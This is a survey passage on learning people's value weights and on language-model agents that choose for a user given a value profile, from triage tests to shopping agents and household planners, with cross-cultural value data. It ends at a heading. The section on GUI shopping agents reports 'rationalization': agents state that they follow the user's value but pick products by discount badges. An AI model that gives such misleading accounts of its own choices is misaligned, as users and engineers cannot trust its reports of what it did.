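$$L = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons. The error is smallest when $p$ equals $y$ for every pair. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that the learned scores of the compared plans are then correct except for a constant, which is the same for all of them, provided that a chain of comparisons links all the plans. Adding a constant to every plan's score cannot change which plan has the highest weighted total.

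The size of the difference matters because weights trade one value against another. Suppose we know only that the taxi ranks first, the bus second and the walk third for comfort, and that the order is reversed for thrift. If the taxi scores (9, 1) for comfort and thrift and the walk scores (1, 9), the bus could score (4, 4) or (6, 6). If the bus scores (4, 4), weights of 0.55 for comfort and 0.45 for thrift represent a traveller who likes the taxi best and the bus least. If the bus scores (6, 6), no weights represent that traveller, because the weighted totals for the taxi and the walk always add up to 10 and so cannot both exceed 6.

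Real experts would find it hard to state an answer like 0.57. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that experts could rate each plan on a scale and the program could calculate $y$ from the ratings. This brings back the problem of units. A lead of one point on a five-point scale gives 0.73, while the same lead, two points on a ten-point scale, gives 0.88. If the experts on comfort used ten points and those on thrift used five, differences in comfort would count double. The simulations avoid the problem because the program calculates every answer from the true scores.

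### Inferring the weights from behaviour

Once it has a grounding, the program looks for weights that would explain what the agent does. The procedure adapts a method called *maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning*. It starts from a guess at the weights and repeats four steps:

1. Combine the rewards $R_{v_i}$ for the separate values into one, using the current weights: $R_j(s,a) = \sum_i w_i R_{v_i}(s,a)$.
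2. Calculate a policy that suits this combined reward. The policy is partly random, so that better actions are more likely but every action keeps some chance.
3. Calculate $\hat\mu(s,a)$, how often this policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and compare it with $\mu(s,a)$, how often the agent does.
4. Adjust each weight:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \lambda \sum_{s,a}\big(\hat\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,a)\big)\,R_{v_i}(s,a)$$

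The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the adjustment. The sum is the amount by which the guessed policy outscores the agent on value $i$. If this amount is positive, the agent probably cares less about that value than the guess implies, so the weight falls.

Suppose the current guess at a driver's weights makes both routes equally likely, and the driver takes the motorway. The driver scores −2.1 for efficiency and −1.2 for sustainability, while the guessed policy averages −1.95 and −1.6. The guessed policy is 0.15 better on efficiency and 0.4 worse on sustainability, so the weight for efficiency falls and the weight for sustainability rises.

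Many weightings can explain the same choice. The driver in the original example gave efficiency a weight of 2/3, but any driver who gives it a weight below 8/11 takes the motorway, including one who does not care about speed. More observations narrow the range of possible weights only if they involve different trade-offs.

### Firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a firefighter works in a burning high-rise building. *Professionalism* means following good practice, and *proximity* means saving as many lives as possible, even under hard conditions. Containing the fire scores 0.8 for professionalism and 0.2 for proximity. Evacuating people scores 1 for proximity, but its professionalism score falls as the fire grows.

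That score also falls by 0.1 if the firefighter knows the building well. This looks like an error, because the paper's text describes evacuation as less professional when the firefighter knows *little* about the building. The method cannot detect such errors and learns whatever grounding the comparisons imply.

In the other task, drivers cross part of the Shanghai road network, and each state is a road segment. The researchers calculate sustainability from fuel use, efficiency from travel time, and comfort from a penalty that is higher on faster roads.

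The simulated agents had various fixed weights, and each experiment was run ten times. *Preference accuracy* was the share of 1,000 random pairs of plans that the learned model ranked the same way as the true model, with very small differences treated as ties.

| | Firefighters | Shanghai roads |
|---|---|---|
| States | 1,200 | 714 |
| Values | 2 | 3 |
| Simulated profiles | 6 | 10 |
| Accuracy with learned grounding and true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
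| Accuracy with learned grounding and inferred weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |
| Average error in matching behaviour | below 0.005 | 0 |
| Largest error in an inferred weight | 0.002 | 0.22 |

The error in matching behaviour is the average gap between $\hat\mu$ and $\mu$. For the firefighters, even a poor match could give a small error, because there are 8,400 combinations of state and action. If the counts refer to a run of 50 actions, the average count is only about 0.006. The agents' scores are a clearer check. Agents with weights of 0.4 for professionalism and 0.6 for proximity averaged 4.53 and 3.28 on the two values, and the policies learned from them averaged 4.52 and 3.26.

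These results do not show that the method can infer weights from a record of what an agent did. The researchers built the agents, so they calculated $\mu$ directly from the agents' true policies. This gave the program the exact frequency with which an agent would take each action in each state, which nobody knows for a real person. The procedure can also work from recorded runs, but the experiments do not show how many it would need. Among the firefighters, a change of 0.2 in the weights changes average professionalism by only 0.10 to 0.15, so detecting such a change would take enough runs to estimate the average more precisely than that.

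The agents also match the method's assumptions exactly. Each one uses a weighted sum of values, so the tests include no agent like the traveller who insists on minimum levels and takes the bus. The firefighters also randomise their actions by the same procedure that the program uses in step 2. The results don't show what happens when an agent follows a priority order, changes its mind or makes other kinds of mistakes.

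In the road simulation, the program inferred weights for one group of drivers that differed considerably from their true weights but produced exactly the same routes. The true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, and the inferred weights were 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fast roads also tend to save fuel, so sustainability and efficiency usually favour the same segments. Another likely reason is that these drivers always take their best route, whereas the firefighters act with some randomness. A small change in a driver's weights may therefore leave the route unchanged, while a similar change for a firefighter slightly alters how often they take each action.

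The mistaken weights would matter if the roads changed. Suppose a new detour saves one unit of fuel, adds 0.3 units of time and is equally comfortable. Under the true weights, the driver would lose $0.67 \times 0.3 \approx 0.20$ from the extra time and gain nothing from the fuel saved. Under the inferred weights, the driver would gain $0.148 - 0.447 \times 0.3 \approx 0.01$, so a planner using them would wrongly recommend the detour, even though it had matched this driver's earlier routes perfectly. The error also shows in the random comparisons, where this profile has the lowest accuracy in the table, 95.0 per cent.

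Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did not test the same weighting for all agents, but their firefighter scores allow a rough estimate of how much agents would lose under one. If every agent had to follow the policy for weights of 0.4 and 0.6, those who care only about professionalism would average 4.53 on that value instead of 4.91, and those who care only about proximity would average 3.28 on it instead of 3.50. If each group had to follow the policy for agents who care only about the other value, these averages would be 4.25 and 2.92. A compromise weighting therefore avoids a good part of the loss in this task, but the researchers chose both the rewards and the range of profiles.

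### Groups of agents with similar weights

In their study of societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give each group, or *cluster*, of similar agents one weighting. The program has to find both the groups and the weightings. An intermediate number of groups is a compromise between a single group, which would amount to a universal value hierarchy, and one group per agent, which would give every agent an individual profile.

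This method needs simpler answers than the numbers described above. Each agent only has to say which of two plans is better, or that they are equal, once for every value and once overall. The program then alternates between two steps, a procedure known as *expectation-maximisation*:

- It assigns each agent to the group whose weights best predict the agent's overall preferences.
- It adjusts each group's weights to suit its members, and adjusts the shared grounding to suit everybody's answers about the separate values.

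The main measure of success is *representativeness*. If $J$ is the set of agents and $d_j$ the share of agent $j$'s comparisons that the group's weights get wrong, then

$$\text{representativeness} = 1 - \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} d_j$$

More groups usually raise this score, so the researchers add a measure called *conciseness*, the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. It is low if two groups are nearly the same. The program looks for the grouping that minimises

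$$\frac{1 - \text{representativeness}}{1 + \text{conciseness}}$$

but gives priority to a grounding that agrees with the agents' answers. It also keeps asking the agents about plans that the groups' current policies produce. This corrects errors that matter for those policies and that a fixed set of comparisons might not reveal.

The researchers tested the method on a smaller, 400-state version of the firefighter task and on a task in which a car crosses a grid of roads. The car's values are achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumps). The firefighter task had 15 simulated agents, three for each of five weightings. The car task had 28, two for each of fourteen weightings. The researchers ran each method ten times with different random seeds and held out half of each agent's initial comparisons for testing.

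The researchers compared the new method with their own earlier grouping method, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and with an existing algorithm, PbMORL. PbMORL learns rewards and policies for many possible weights but does not group agents, so they assigned each agent to whichever of a set of evenly spaced weightings fit it best. The table gives average representativeness.

| Method | Firefighters | Car |
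|---|---|---|
| New group method | 0.968 | 0.908 |
| PbMORL | 0.922 | 0.890 |
| Earlier group method | 0.915 | 0.771 |

The new method did best in both tasks, although its lead over PbMORL in the car task was small. It used four groups in most of the firefighter runs and five in the rest, and four to six in the car task. About five weightings were enough to predict roughly 91 per cent of the preferences of car agents with fourteen different profiles. No run used a single weighting for all agents, so the study does not show how much of that accuracy depends on having groups.

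An average like this can also hide an agent that the grouping serves badly. With 15 agents, a score of 0.968 could mean that every agent's group is right about 97 per cent of the time, or that 14 agents have a perfect match and the last has only 52 per cent, barely better than a coin toss. A planner for real people would need to report the worst match as well as the average.

The shared grounding was harder to learn than it appears from the representativeness scores. All the car agents had the same true grounding, yet the learned grounding matched only 75 per cent of their comparisons on comfort, against 88 or 89 per cent on safety and achievement. In the firefighter task, just under half of the groups' weightings produced an exactly Pareto-optimal policy, though the others came close. Sometimes two groups with different weights ended up with the same policy, so the distinction between them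 made no practical difference.

Another obstacle is the number of questions. The settings for the firefighter task imply 400 rounds in which 11 agents each judge 300 pairs of plans. That makes 1.32 million judgments, or 88,000 per agent, and each judgment consists of three answers. Simulated agents can supply these answers instantly, but no person could. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications would need fewer queries.

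### Swiss rail travellers

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier group method on a Swiss survey in which 388 rail travellers each chose between two routes nine times, making 3,492 choices. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. Of the three papers, this one makes the most direct comparison, because it also tested a single weighting for everybody.

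The travellers stated only which route they preferred, so the researchers defined how the routes compared on three values. They counted the faster route as more time-efficient and the cheaper one as more cost-efficient. A route was more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28 per cent of cases where neither route met both conditions, the researchers did not specify which was more comfortable, and the program could score comfort in whatever way fit the travellers' choices.

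| Model | Choices matched |
|---|---|
| One weighting, with the grounding learned beforehand | 75.0% |
| One weighting, with grounding and weights learned together | 80.7% |
| Two groups | 81.5% |
| Three groups | 84.5% |
| One weighting, with a looser grounding | 89.5% |
| One function for everybody, without values | 96.4% |

Using three groups instead of one weighting raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, or about one more correct choice for every three travellers. Some of that gain would probably appear even if all travellers had the same priorities, because each made only nine choices and the program assigned each traveller to the group that best fitted those same choices.

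The strictness of the grounding made a larger difference. A single weighting matched between 75.0 and 89.5 per cent of the choices, depending on how closely the learned scores had to agree with the researchers' definitions of the values. The version that matched 89.5 per cent did better than the three groups with the strict grounding, but its scores for time efficiency agreed with only 64 per cent of the comparisons on that value, so the label "time efficiency" no longer describes what the program is measuring.

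Even the strict version has this problem to some extent. Its single weighting put 99 per cent of the weight on comfort, which would be strange for people comparing fares and journey times. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the program exploited the cases in which they had left comfort unspecified. If so, the learned "comfort" score also reflects other things travellers care about, and the weight is a poor measure of how much they value comfort.

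The figure of 96.4 per cent comes from a neural network that predicted choices directly from the four features of the routes, without separate values or groups. No two travellers compared the same pair of routes, so a flexible function could fit each person's choices separately without any conflict between them. The figure therefore does not show that one standard suits nearly everybody. The researchers do not mention setting any choices aside for testing, so the network may also have memorised some of them. They conclude that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values, and they accept lower accuracy in return for a model whose predictions can be explained.

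The group that put comfort first had about 262 travellers on average, the group that put time first had 88 and the group that put cost first had 38. Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the time group but 9 per cent of the whole sample, and people on shopping trips made up 16 per cent of the cost group but 8 per cent of the whole sample. The program had no information about trip purpose, so these differences make it unlikely that the groups are only noise.

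None of this tests whether travellers share a grounding, because the researchers applied the same definitions to everybody. The learned grounding agreed perfectly with those definitions, which shows only that the network could learn them. If travellers' groundings differ, a program that uses one grounding for everybody will wrongly treat the difference as a difference in weight. For example, it will assign too low a weight for comfort to somebody who welcomes changing trains as a chance to stretch their legs.

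The weights behind the pattern of business and shopping trips may depend on the traveller or on the journey. The survey data cannot show which, because each person reported only one purpose. The same person might pay for speed on a business trip but look for the cheapest ticket on a shopping trip. In their study of single agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose weights that depend on the context. For example, a driver might normally favour efficiency but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. A planner would then need to learn several sets of weights for each agent, and when each set applies, from the same limited record of behaviour.

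## Language-model agents given a value profile

A planner can put a person's weights into a formula. It can also describe the person to a *large language model*, a program trained on huge amounts of text to respond to written requests (*prompts*), and have the model choose on the person's behalf. Using a language model saves much of the work that formal models need, because nobody has to score every proposition in advance. Once the person or experimenter has supplied the profile, the language model provides the grounding by working out how well each option serves each value.

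### High and low attributes in medical triage

Several studies use a test that Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. It has 62 short scenarios about *triage*, the decision about which patients to treat first. Each scenario tests one of six attributes of the decision-maker:

- protocol focus (sticking to the rules);
- fairness;
- risk aversion;
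- continuing care (staying with the current patient);
- moral desert (favouring patients who have behaved well);
- utilitarianism (doing the most good overall).

In one scenario, an ambulance has room for one patient. The crew has just loaded a man when they hear that he is an armed robber and that the shop clerk he shot is in equally serious condition. Taking the robber to hospital counts as high on continuing care, and unloading him to take the clerk counts as low.

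The profile is a prompt that defines one attribute and describes how somebody high or low on it behaves. Hu and colleagues measured how often the model picked the option with the matching label, and compared this with the same model's choices when the prompt mentioned no attribute. They also tried a voting procedure in which the model answers five times under the target profile and five times under the opposite one. An option gains a vote each time the model picks it under the target profile and loses one each time the model picks it under the opposite profile.

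The best of the four models, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Prompt | High target | Low target |
|---|---|---|
| No attribute | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Attribute stated | 79.6% | 76.1% |
| Attribute stated, with voting | 83.0% | 86.4% |

Not every model could follow the profile. When the prompt stated the attribute, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon model matched 58.3 per cent of high targets and 38.6 per cent of low ones, slightly less than when the prompt left the attribute out.

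The two figures in the first row add up to 100, as they do for all four models, because a model that isn't given the target gives the same answers in both cases, and each answer matches one target and misses the other. Any universal value hierarchy would also average 50 per cent, however sensible it was. The test can therefore measure how well a model follows individual profiles, but not whether individual profiles lead to better decisions than a common standard.

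The profiles are also much simpler than those in earlier sections, because each prompt states only one attribute. Someone who cares a lot about both continuing care and moral desert has a reason to keep the robber in the ambulance and a reason to unload him. A threshold, ranking or weight could settle that conflict.

The scenario writers assigned the labels, and at least one other researcher reviewed them. Hu and colleagues intended the labels to be obvious, but some are open to argument. In another scenario, a medic and an inexperienced colleague have six patients. They can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance of survival, or take three each, giving the medic's patients a high chance and the colleague's a low one. The writers gave the second option the label for high risk aversion. If the chances are 50 per cent in the first case and 90 and 10 per cent in the second, both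 options save three people on average, but the number saved varies less under the second (a standard deviation of about 0.7 against 1.2), which supports the label. Somebody who thinks about the colleague's patients could still reasonably call the first option the cautious one.

Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) built *ALIGN*, a software framework for comparing such decision-makers, and ran the triage test on four newer models. Stating the attribute raised average accuracy from about 50 per cent to between 65.7 and 75.3 per cent. Kaleido, a specialised model that estimates how relevant a value is to an option and whether the option supports it, reached 82.6 per cent. It matched every target on protocol focus, but the dataset has only three scenarios for that attribute. It scored 50 per cent on fairness, no better than a fixed rule.

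ALIGN also includes a test in which the profile in the prompt describes a demographic group, such as people with an income of at least $100,000, and the model has to predict the group's answers to opinion surveys. This helped much less. For Llama 3.3, the largest of the four models, average accuracy rose from 58.6 to 58.8 per cent, but for the high-income group it fell from 70.0 to 56.4 per cent. A designer who doesn't know a user's values therefore can't count on income or education as a substitute.

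### Weights that a language model writes

In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the language model set out its reasoning as a weighted comparison. They report frequent labelling errors in the original triage dataset, so they revised it and expanded it to 200 examples. Their method has four steps:

1. The model lists the options and the relevant features of each, such as the severity of an injury or a patient's social status.
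2. It gives each feature a weight in light of the stated priority, and the program sets very small weights to zero. If the priority is fairness, social status should drop out.
3. The model turns its descriptions into numbers, and the program adds up the weighted scores.
4. The option with the highest total wins, and the model writes an explanation.

The baseline in the table is a simpler procedure that takes a majority vote over three answers. Each cell gives the accuracy for high targets, then for low targets.

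| Model | Majority vote | DecisionFlow |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0%, 49.5% | 90.5%, 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 85.5%, 15.5% | 77.7%, 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 90.5%, 37.5% | 76.2%, 52.7% |

DecisionFlow improves accuracy on low targets, where all three models are less accurate. For the two weaker models, it also lowers accuracy on high targets, so Llama's average rises by only 0.4 points. Even without a profile, the models tend to choose the high options. They follow a profile best when it matches those choices, so they serve people with less common priorities worst.

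The weights in step 2 also differ from those in an ordinary value profile, because DecisionFlow allows a feature to have a different weight for each option. A language model comparing the taxi, at (9, 1) for comfort and thrift, with the walk, at (1, 9), could give comfort a weight of 0.9 for the taxi and 0.1 for the walk, with the rest of the weight on thrift. Both options would score 8.2, but no single traveller would have both sets of priorities. A designer who wants the weights to represent a person would have to fix them before the model sees the options. Chen and colleagues also had people check each step, and found that scoring and filtering needed the most improvement.

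### Shopping for Sarah

In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied agents on tasks that take many steps, whereas triage scenarios end after one choice. They built copies of six types of website, including a shop, a flight search and a restaurant guide, and set 14 tasks, such as buying headphones or renting a car. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator.

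The prompt introduced the user as Sarah, a 30-year-old who cares about one thing, and defined that thing. It was a general value in some runs, such as frugality, tradition or universalism, and a more concrete preference in others, such as vegan food or luxury. In a third set of runs, the prompt included neither. About a quarter of all runs failed to reach the final page, which left 427 for analysis.

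Gebreegziabher and colleagues compared runs by counting the pairs of consecutive actions in each. The run "search, filter, select" contains the pairs "search, filter" and "filter, select". The run "search, filter, scroll, select" shares only the first of these. They measured the overlap with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two runs contain the same pairs in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common. It is about 0.41 for these two runs.

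Similarity averaged 0.17 between runs with the same stated value or preference and 0.08 between runs with different ones. The profile therefore affected the agents' behaviour, but even agents with the same profile usually acted quite differently. The researchers compared all pairs of runs, apparently including runs on different tasks, which would lower both averages.

The agents' written reasoning often seemed to follow the profile more closely than their actions did. When Sarah valued tradition, one agent planned to look for family-owned or long-established cafés. In other runs with that profile, agents stated the same intention but then filtered for more than four stars and took the first result. When Sarah valued frugality, agents buying headphones consistently took the first pair with a discount badge and called the choice frugal, even when comparable pairs without a badge cost less.

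Gebreegziabher and colleagues call it *rationalization* when an agent uses the language of the value but follows a generic cue. They show how common this was in a diagram but don't give a percentage. The prompt told agents to report how they were thinking about Sarah's value, so some of this language may only reflect that instruction. An engineer who checks only the written reasoning would overestimate how well the agent follows the profile.

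On the six tasks with discount and bestseller badges, GPT-4o agents with a stated value averaged 2.6 steps, compared with 5.9 on the other tasks. Claude and DeepSeek agents also took far fewer steps on the tasks with badges, while the difference for Operator was small and could be due to chance. Buying something in the shop took fewer steps than renting a car, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap remained when the researchers controlled for task type.

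Runs that followed the value averaged 1.8 more steps than runs that went against it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe this as a medium to large effect that explains 13 per cent of the variation in steps. However, the test statistic they report implies only about 3 per cent, which is a small effect. A longer search is therefore not a reliable sign that an agent is following the profile.

Without any stated value, the agents favoured cheap and highly rated products. All the milk and headphones they bought were among the cheapest 40 per cent on offer. This evidence is limited to 55 runs across all tasks and agents, but it suggests that leaving out the profile does not make an agent neutral. Every user then gets the model's default priorities, which act as an unstated universal hierarchy. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have different defaults or give less weight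 to badges.

### Seven weights and a symbolic planner

*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents *ValuePlanner*, which uses a fuller profile. It controls an agent in a simulated home that must decide what is worth doing because it has no assigned task. The profile weights seven values adapted from Schwartz's list: physical security, a secure environment, hedonism, stimulation, achievement, stewardship (looking after the home) and enrichment (making everyday activities more meaningful). Zhang and colleagues left out power, tradition and universalism because they saw no place for them in the life of an agent living alone, so the profile cannot represent somebody who puts tradition first.

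The agent tries to maximise its *total gain*, the weighted sum of how much a course of action adds to each value. The system works as follows:

1. A language model, the *generator*, proposes a list of subgoals, such as a clean table or a full cup.
2. A second one, the *critic*, considers whether other subgoals would bring a higher total gain and suggests changes. The two repeat this four times in the main experiments.
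3. An ordinary symbolic planner called Fast Downward searches for actions that achieve each subgoal.
4. After each subgoal, a language model revises the rest of the list.

The critic can only estimate the gains, because the agent has not acted yet. After the run, a separate evaluator, also a language model, scores the whole course of action from 0 to 10 on each value.

Zhang and colleagues compared ValuePlanner with four other language-model agents in ten situations: five profiles with two starting conditions each (for example, rested or exhausted). *Preference alignment* measures how well the evaluator could work out the agent's ranking of values from its behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match.

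| | ValuePlanner | Other four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 17.1 | 7.6–11.9 |
| Preference alignment | 0.80 | 0.75–0.81 |
| Types of action used | 16.1 | 7.3–10.6 |

ValuePlanner got much more done but followed the profile no more closely than the other agents. The agent with the lowest total gain had the highest preference alignment. An agent can raise its total by doing more to serve any of the seven values, whatever their weights, so a high total gain is weak evidence of personalisation.

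Other results show more clearly that the weights matter. From the same starting condition, an agent with a hedonist profile spent its time on leisure, while one with a stewardship profile cleaned. As the researchers gradually moved weight from one of these values to the other, the gains shifted in the same direction. In a separate study, people who saw 16 courses of action guessed the agent's ranking of values better than chance. The experiments did not include an agent with the same weights for every user, so they cannot show how much a personal profile improves on a common one.

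The symbolic planner guarantees only that the plan can be carried out in the planner's model of the home. Zhang and colleagues also treat its failure to find a plan as proof that the subgoal is unreachable, which is too strong a conclusion because they stop each search after 15 seconds. More importantly, Fast Downward does not check subgoals against the profile, so it will look for an efficient way to achieve whatever the generator proposes, even something the user would hate.

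The threshold filter in STRIPS-VFR forbids every action that adds an unacceptable proposition, whereas a prompt can only make such an action less likely. A designer could add the filter to ValuePlanner's symbolic planner, which already uses a STRIPS-style description of the world. The guarantee would then depend on the scores, because the filter would allow a dangerous action if a language model scored it as safe.

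### ValuePilot and people's own ratings

*ValuePilot* is the only system in this section tested on real people's self-reported profiles. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a small language model to score actions and a formula to produce the final ranking. They first had GPT-4 write nearly 12,000 household scenarios with about 100,000 possible actions and score the actions from −1 to 1 on curiosity, energy, safety, happiness, intimacy and fairness. Four reviewers removed implausible examples. A neural network then learned to predict the scores for new scenarios. About two thirds of its predictions for scenarios were within 0.2 of the scores in the dataset.

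The user rates the importance of each value from 0 to 1. ValuePilot then ranks the actions in five steps:

1. It pushes each rating towards 0 or 1, so that 0.7 becomes about 0.88 and 0.3 becomes about 0.12. The result is $p'$.
2. It compares the strength of the action's score $\rho$ with the user's interest in the value:

$$d = 1 - \big|\,|\rho| - p'\,\big|$$

3. It mixes this match with the score itself:

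$$r = 0.3\,d + 0.7\,\rho$$

4. It multiplies $r$ by a number between about 0.5 and 0.73 that depends on how relevant the value is to the scenario.
5. It compares the actions in pairs on each value, weights the results by $p'$, and ranks each action by how far it beats the others on average. This follows PROMETHEE, an outranking method like ELECTRE that gives every option a net score.

The second step ignores the score's sign, so if a user gives safety the highest rating, a very dangerous action ($\rho = -1$) counts as an excellent match. Its $r$ is about −0.4, while a neutral action gets 0 and a very safe one gets 1. For the values a user cares about most, a loss therefore counts only about 40 per cent as much as an equal gain.

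ValuePilot's adjustment of the scores can change the recommendation. Suppose a user gives both curiosity and safety the highest rating and is deciding whether to explore a crumbling attic. Exploring scores 0.5 for curiosity and −1 for safety, and staying downstairs scores 0 for both. With equal weights, a plain weighted sum favours staying downstairs. ValuePilot changes the scores for exploring to roughly 0.5 and −0.4. If both values are equally relevant to the scenario, it then recommends exploring the attic.

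Luo and colleagues tested ValuePilot on 40 people, just over half of them students. The participants rated the six values and then ranked the possible actions in 11 household scenarios. ValuePilot and seven large language models predicted each person's ranking from their ratings. The language models also received definitions of the values and two participants' answers as examples.

The main measure is the average overlap between the predicted and actual rankings, counting the top action, the top two, and so on down the list. A random order scores more than half, for example 60 per cent with five actions. The table also gives the share of cases in which the method predicted the person's first choice.

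| Method | Overlap | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| ValuePilot | 73.2% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5, the best of the seven language models | 69.2% | 38.0% |
| ValuePilot without the match $d$ | 68.9% | 43.5% |
| ValuePilot without the user's ratings | 61.1% | 31.8% |

The last row is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing individual profiles with a universal hierarchy. Without the ratings, ValuePilot weights all six values equally for everybody and predicts the first choice 14 percentage points less often. That is a considerable drop, but equal weights may be a poor universal standard. If most participants put happiness well above curiosity, a shared set of weights that reflected this would do better, but the study did not test one.

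ValuePilot's lead over GPT-5 is less certain. Luo and colleagues chose 0.3 in step 3 after comparing the results of several settings with human choices. If those choices came from the same 40 people, the comparison with GPT-5 is biased towards ValuePilot. Changing the ranking method could also change the overlap by more than this lead. With a standard utility method in place of PROMETHEE, the overlap fell to 67.1 per cent, below GPT-5. The analytic hierarchy process did almost as well as PROMETHEE, at 72.9 per cent.

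Luo and colleagues asked participants to rank the actions according to the values they had just rated, so the study measures how well the ratings predict people's choices when they are trying to follow those values. Even under these favourable conditions, the best method got participants' first choice wrong more than half the time. The same people might choose differently at home, when they are tired or their wishes conflict with someone else's.

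## How far people's values differ and how well they can be measured

An individual profile can improve on a shared one only if people's priorities differ and somebody can measure the difference. Large surveys show that average priorities are similar in most countries, but that people within each country differ a great deal.

### Similar averages

Schwartz and Bardi's *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (2001) compared the average importance of Schwartz's ten values in 63 nations. Respondents rated 56 or 57 specific items, such as honesty and wealth, as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The three sets of samples covered adults who roughly represented 13 nations or regions within them, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations, and about 19,000 students from 54.

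Among the adults, benevolence came first. Self-direction and universalism tied for second, followed by security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power. Teachers had almost the same order. Students did too, except that achievement came fourth.

Schwartz and Bardi then correlated each nation's ten averages with the averages for the other nations in the same set. A correlation is 1 when two profiles rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The mean correlation was 0.92 for adults, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. Chile had the lowest figure among the adult samples, at 0.80.

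The main exception was Africa, where Black teachers and students rated conformity highest and self-direction unusually low. Students from the six African nations had a mean correlation of only 0.73 with the worldwide average, but 0.94 with their regional average. Unreliable answers in a few samples probably explain part of the gap with the rest of the world, though not the shared African pattern. A planner that used the worldwide average as its universal hierarchy would therefore fit some regions much worse than others.

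Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, checked the consensus on values with three questionnaires. Their data came from 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, and from representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence were important everywhere. Only conformity values showed the pattern expected if people took a shared outlook from their country.

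None of this means that individuals agree. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a rating, a measure of how much it varies between people, then the average of $n$ randomly chosen people varies by only

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

from one sample to the next. Most of Schwartz and Bardi's samples had 180 to 300 people. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the averages of samples of 200 have one of about 0.07. Averaging removes most of the variation that an individual profile is supposed to record.

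Two towns can have the same average ratings even though many residents of each rank the values differently from the average. Suppose that in each town, 60 per cent of people rate comfort 6 and thrift 3, and the rest rate comfort 3 and thrift 5. Both towns average 4.8 for comfort and 3.8 for thrift, which ranks comfort first, but 40 per cent of residents put thrift first.

### Different people in the same country

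Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, object to averages for this reason and count people instead. They used two rounds of the European Social Survey, with 53,441 and 38,974 respondents from 30 countries in total. For each of Schwartz's ten values, they worked out the ranking expected of someone who puts that value first, based on its position on the circle. A person who puts stimulation first, for example, should put hedonism and self-direction next and security, tradition and conformity last. They assigned each respondent to the type whose ranking had the highest correlation with the respondent's answers, if that correlation was at least 0.5.

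The table gives the percentage of people of each type in four countries in the later round. It leaves out the five types that were less common overall.

| | Universalism | Benevolence | Self-direction | Conformity | Tradition | No type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 32.0 | 24.9 | 12.1 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 21.3 |
| Great Britain | 21.8 | 24.7 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 30.5 |
| Poland | 7.8 | 26.5 | 2.8 | 19.9 | 11.7 | 25.8 |
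| Lithuania | 2.0 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 41.3 |

The largest type in any of the 30 countries is Finns who put universalism first, and they make up less than a third of Finland's population. A hierarchy based on the most common type would therefore get most people's top priority wrong in every country. The error would often be small because neighbouring types are similar. For example, the ideal rankings for universalism and benevolence have a correlation of 0.74. But the correlation between the rankings for universalism and conformity is only 0.17, and many people in Poland put conformity first.

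About 30 per cent of respondents did not fit any type. Witte and colleagues describe these people's preferences as diffuse and unsystematic. Some may have unusual priorities. Measurement error could also explain part of the figure, because the questionnaire had only two questions for each value except universalism, which had three.

The number of value groups a study finds depends on its method. Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2016), in *Within-and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, used a statistical program to find the groups and got five across 29 European countries; each country was internally diverse. Their earlier working paper, *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* (2013), reported six groups in 33 countries. *Reconciling the individual and societal level* (2024) found three in a different set of surveys, covering 137,505 people from 76 countries, and described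 each person as a mixture of them. There is no correct number of groups, so a designer who sorts users into groups is choosing a convenient summary.

A planner cannot reliably guess a user's values from age or income. *A New Way to Look at the Data* compared people of different genders, ages, education levels, incomes, countries and religious denominations on 22 survey variables. Two groups' answers overlapped by an average of 93 out of 100 on the paper's measure, and the median difference between groups was 5% of the largest possible on the scale. This may help explain why telling language models a person's demographic group helped so little in the ALIGN study.

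People also ground values differently. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* asked people in several countries for examples of particular values. The examples usually varied more within countries than between them. In a second study, participants reliably matched most examples from another country to the right values. These results give some support to the assumption of a shared grounding, because people recognise examples that they would not have thought of themselves. But a planner needs people to agree on how well an action serves a value, which is harder than recognising that the action serves it.

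### Forced choices in the Moral Machine

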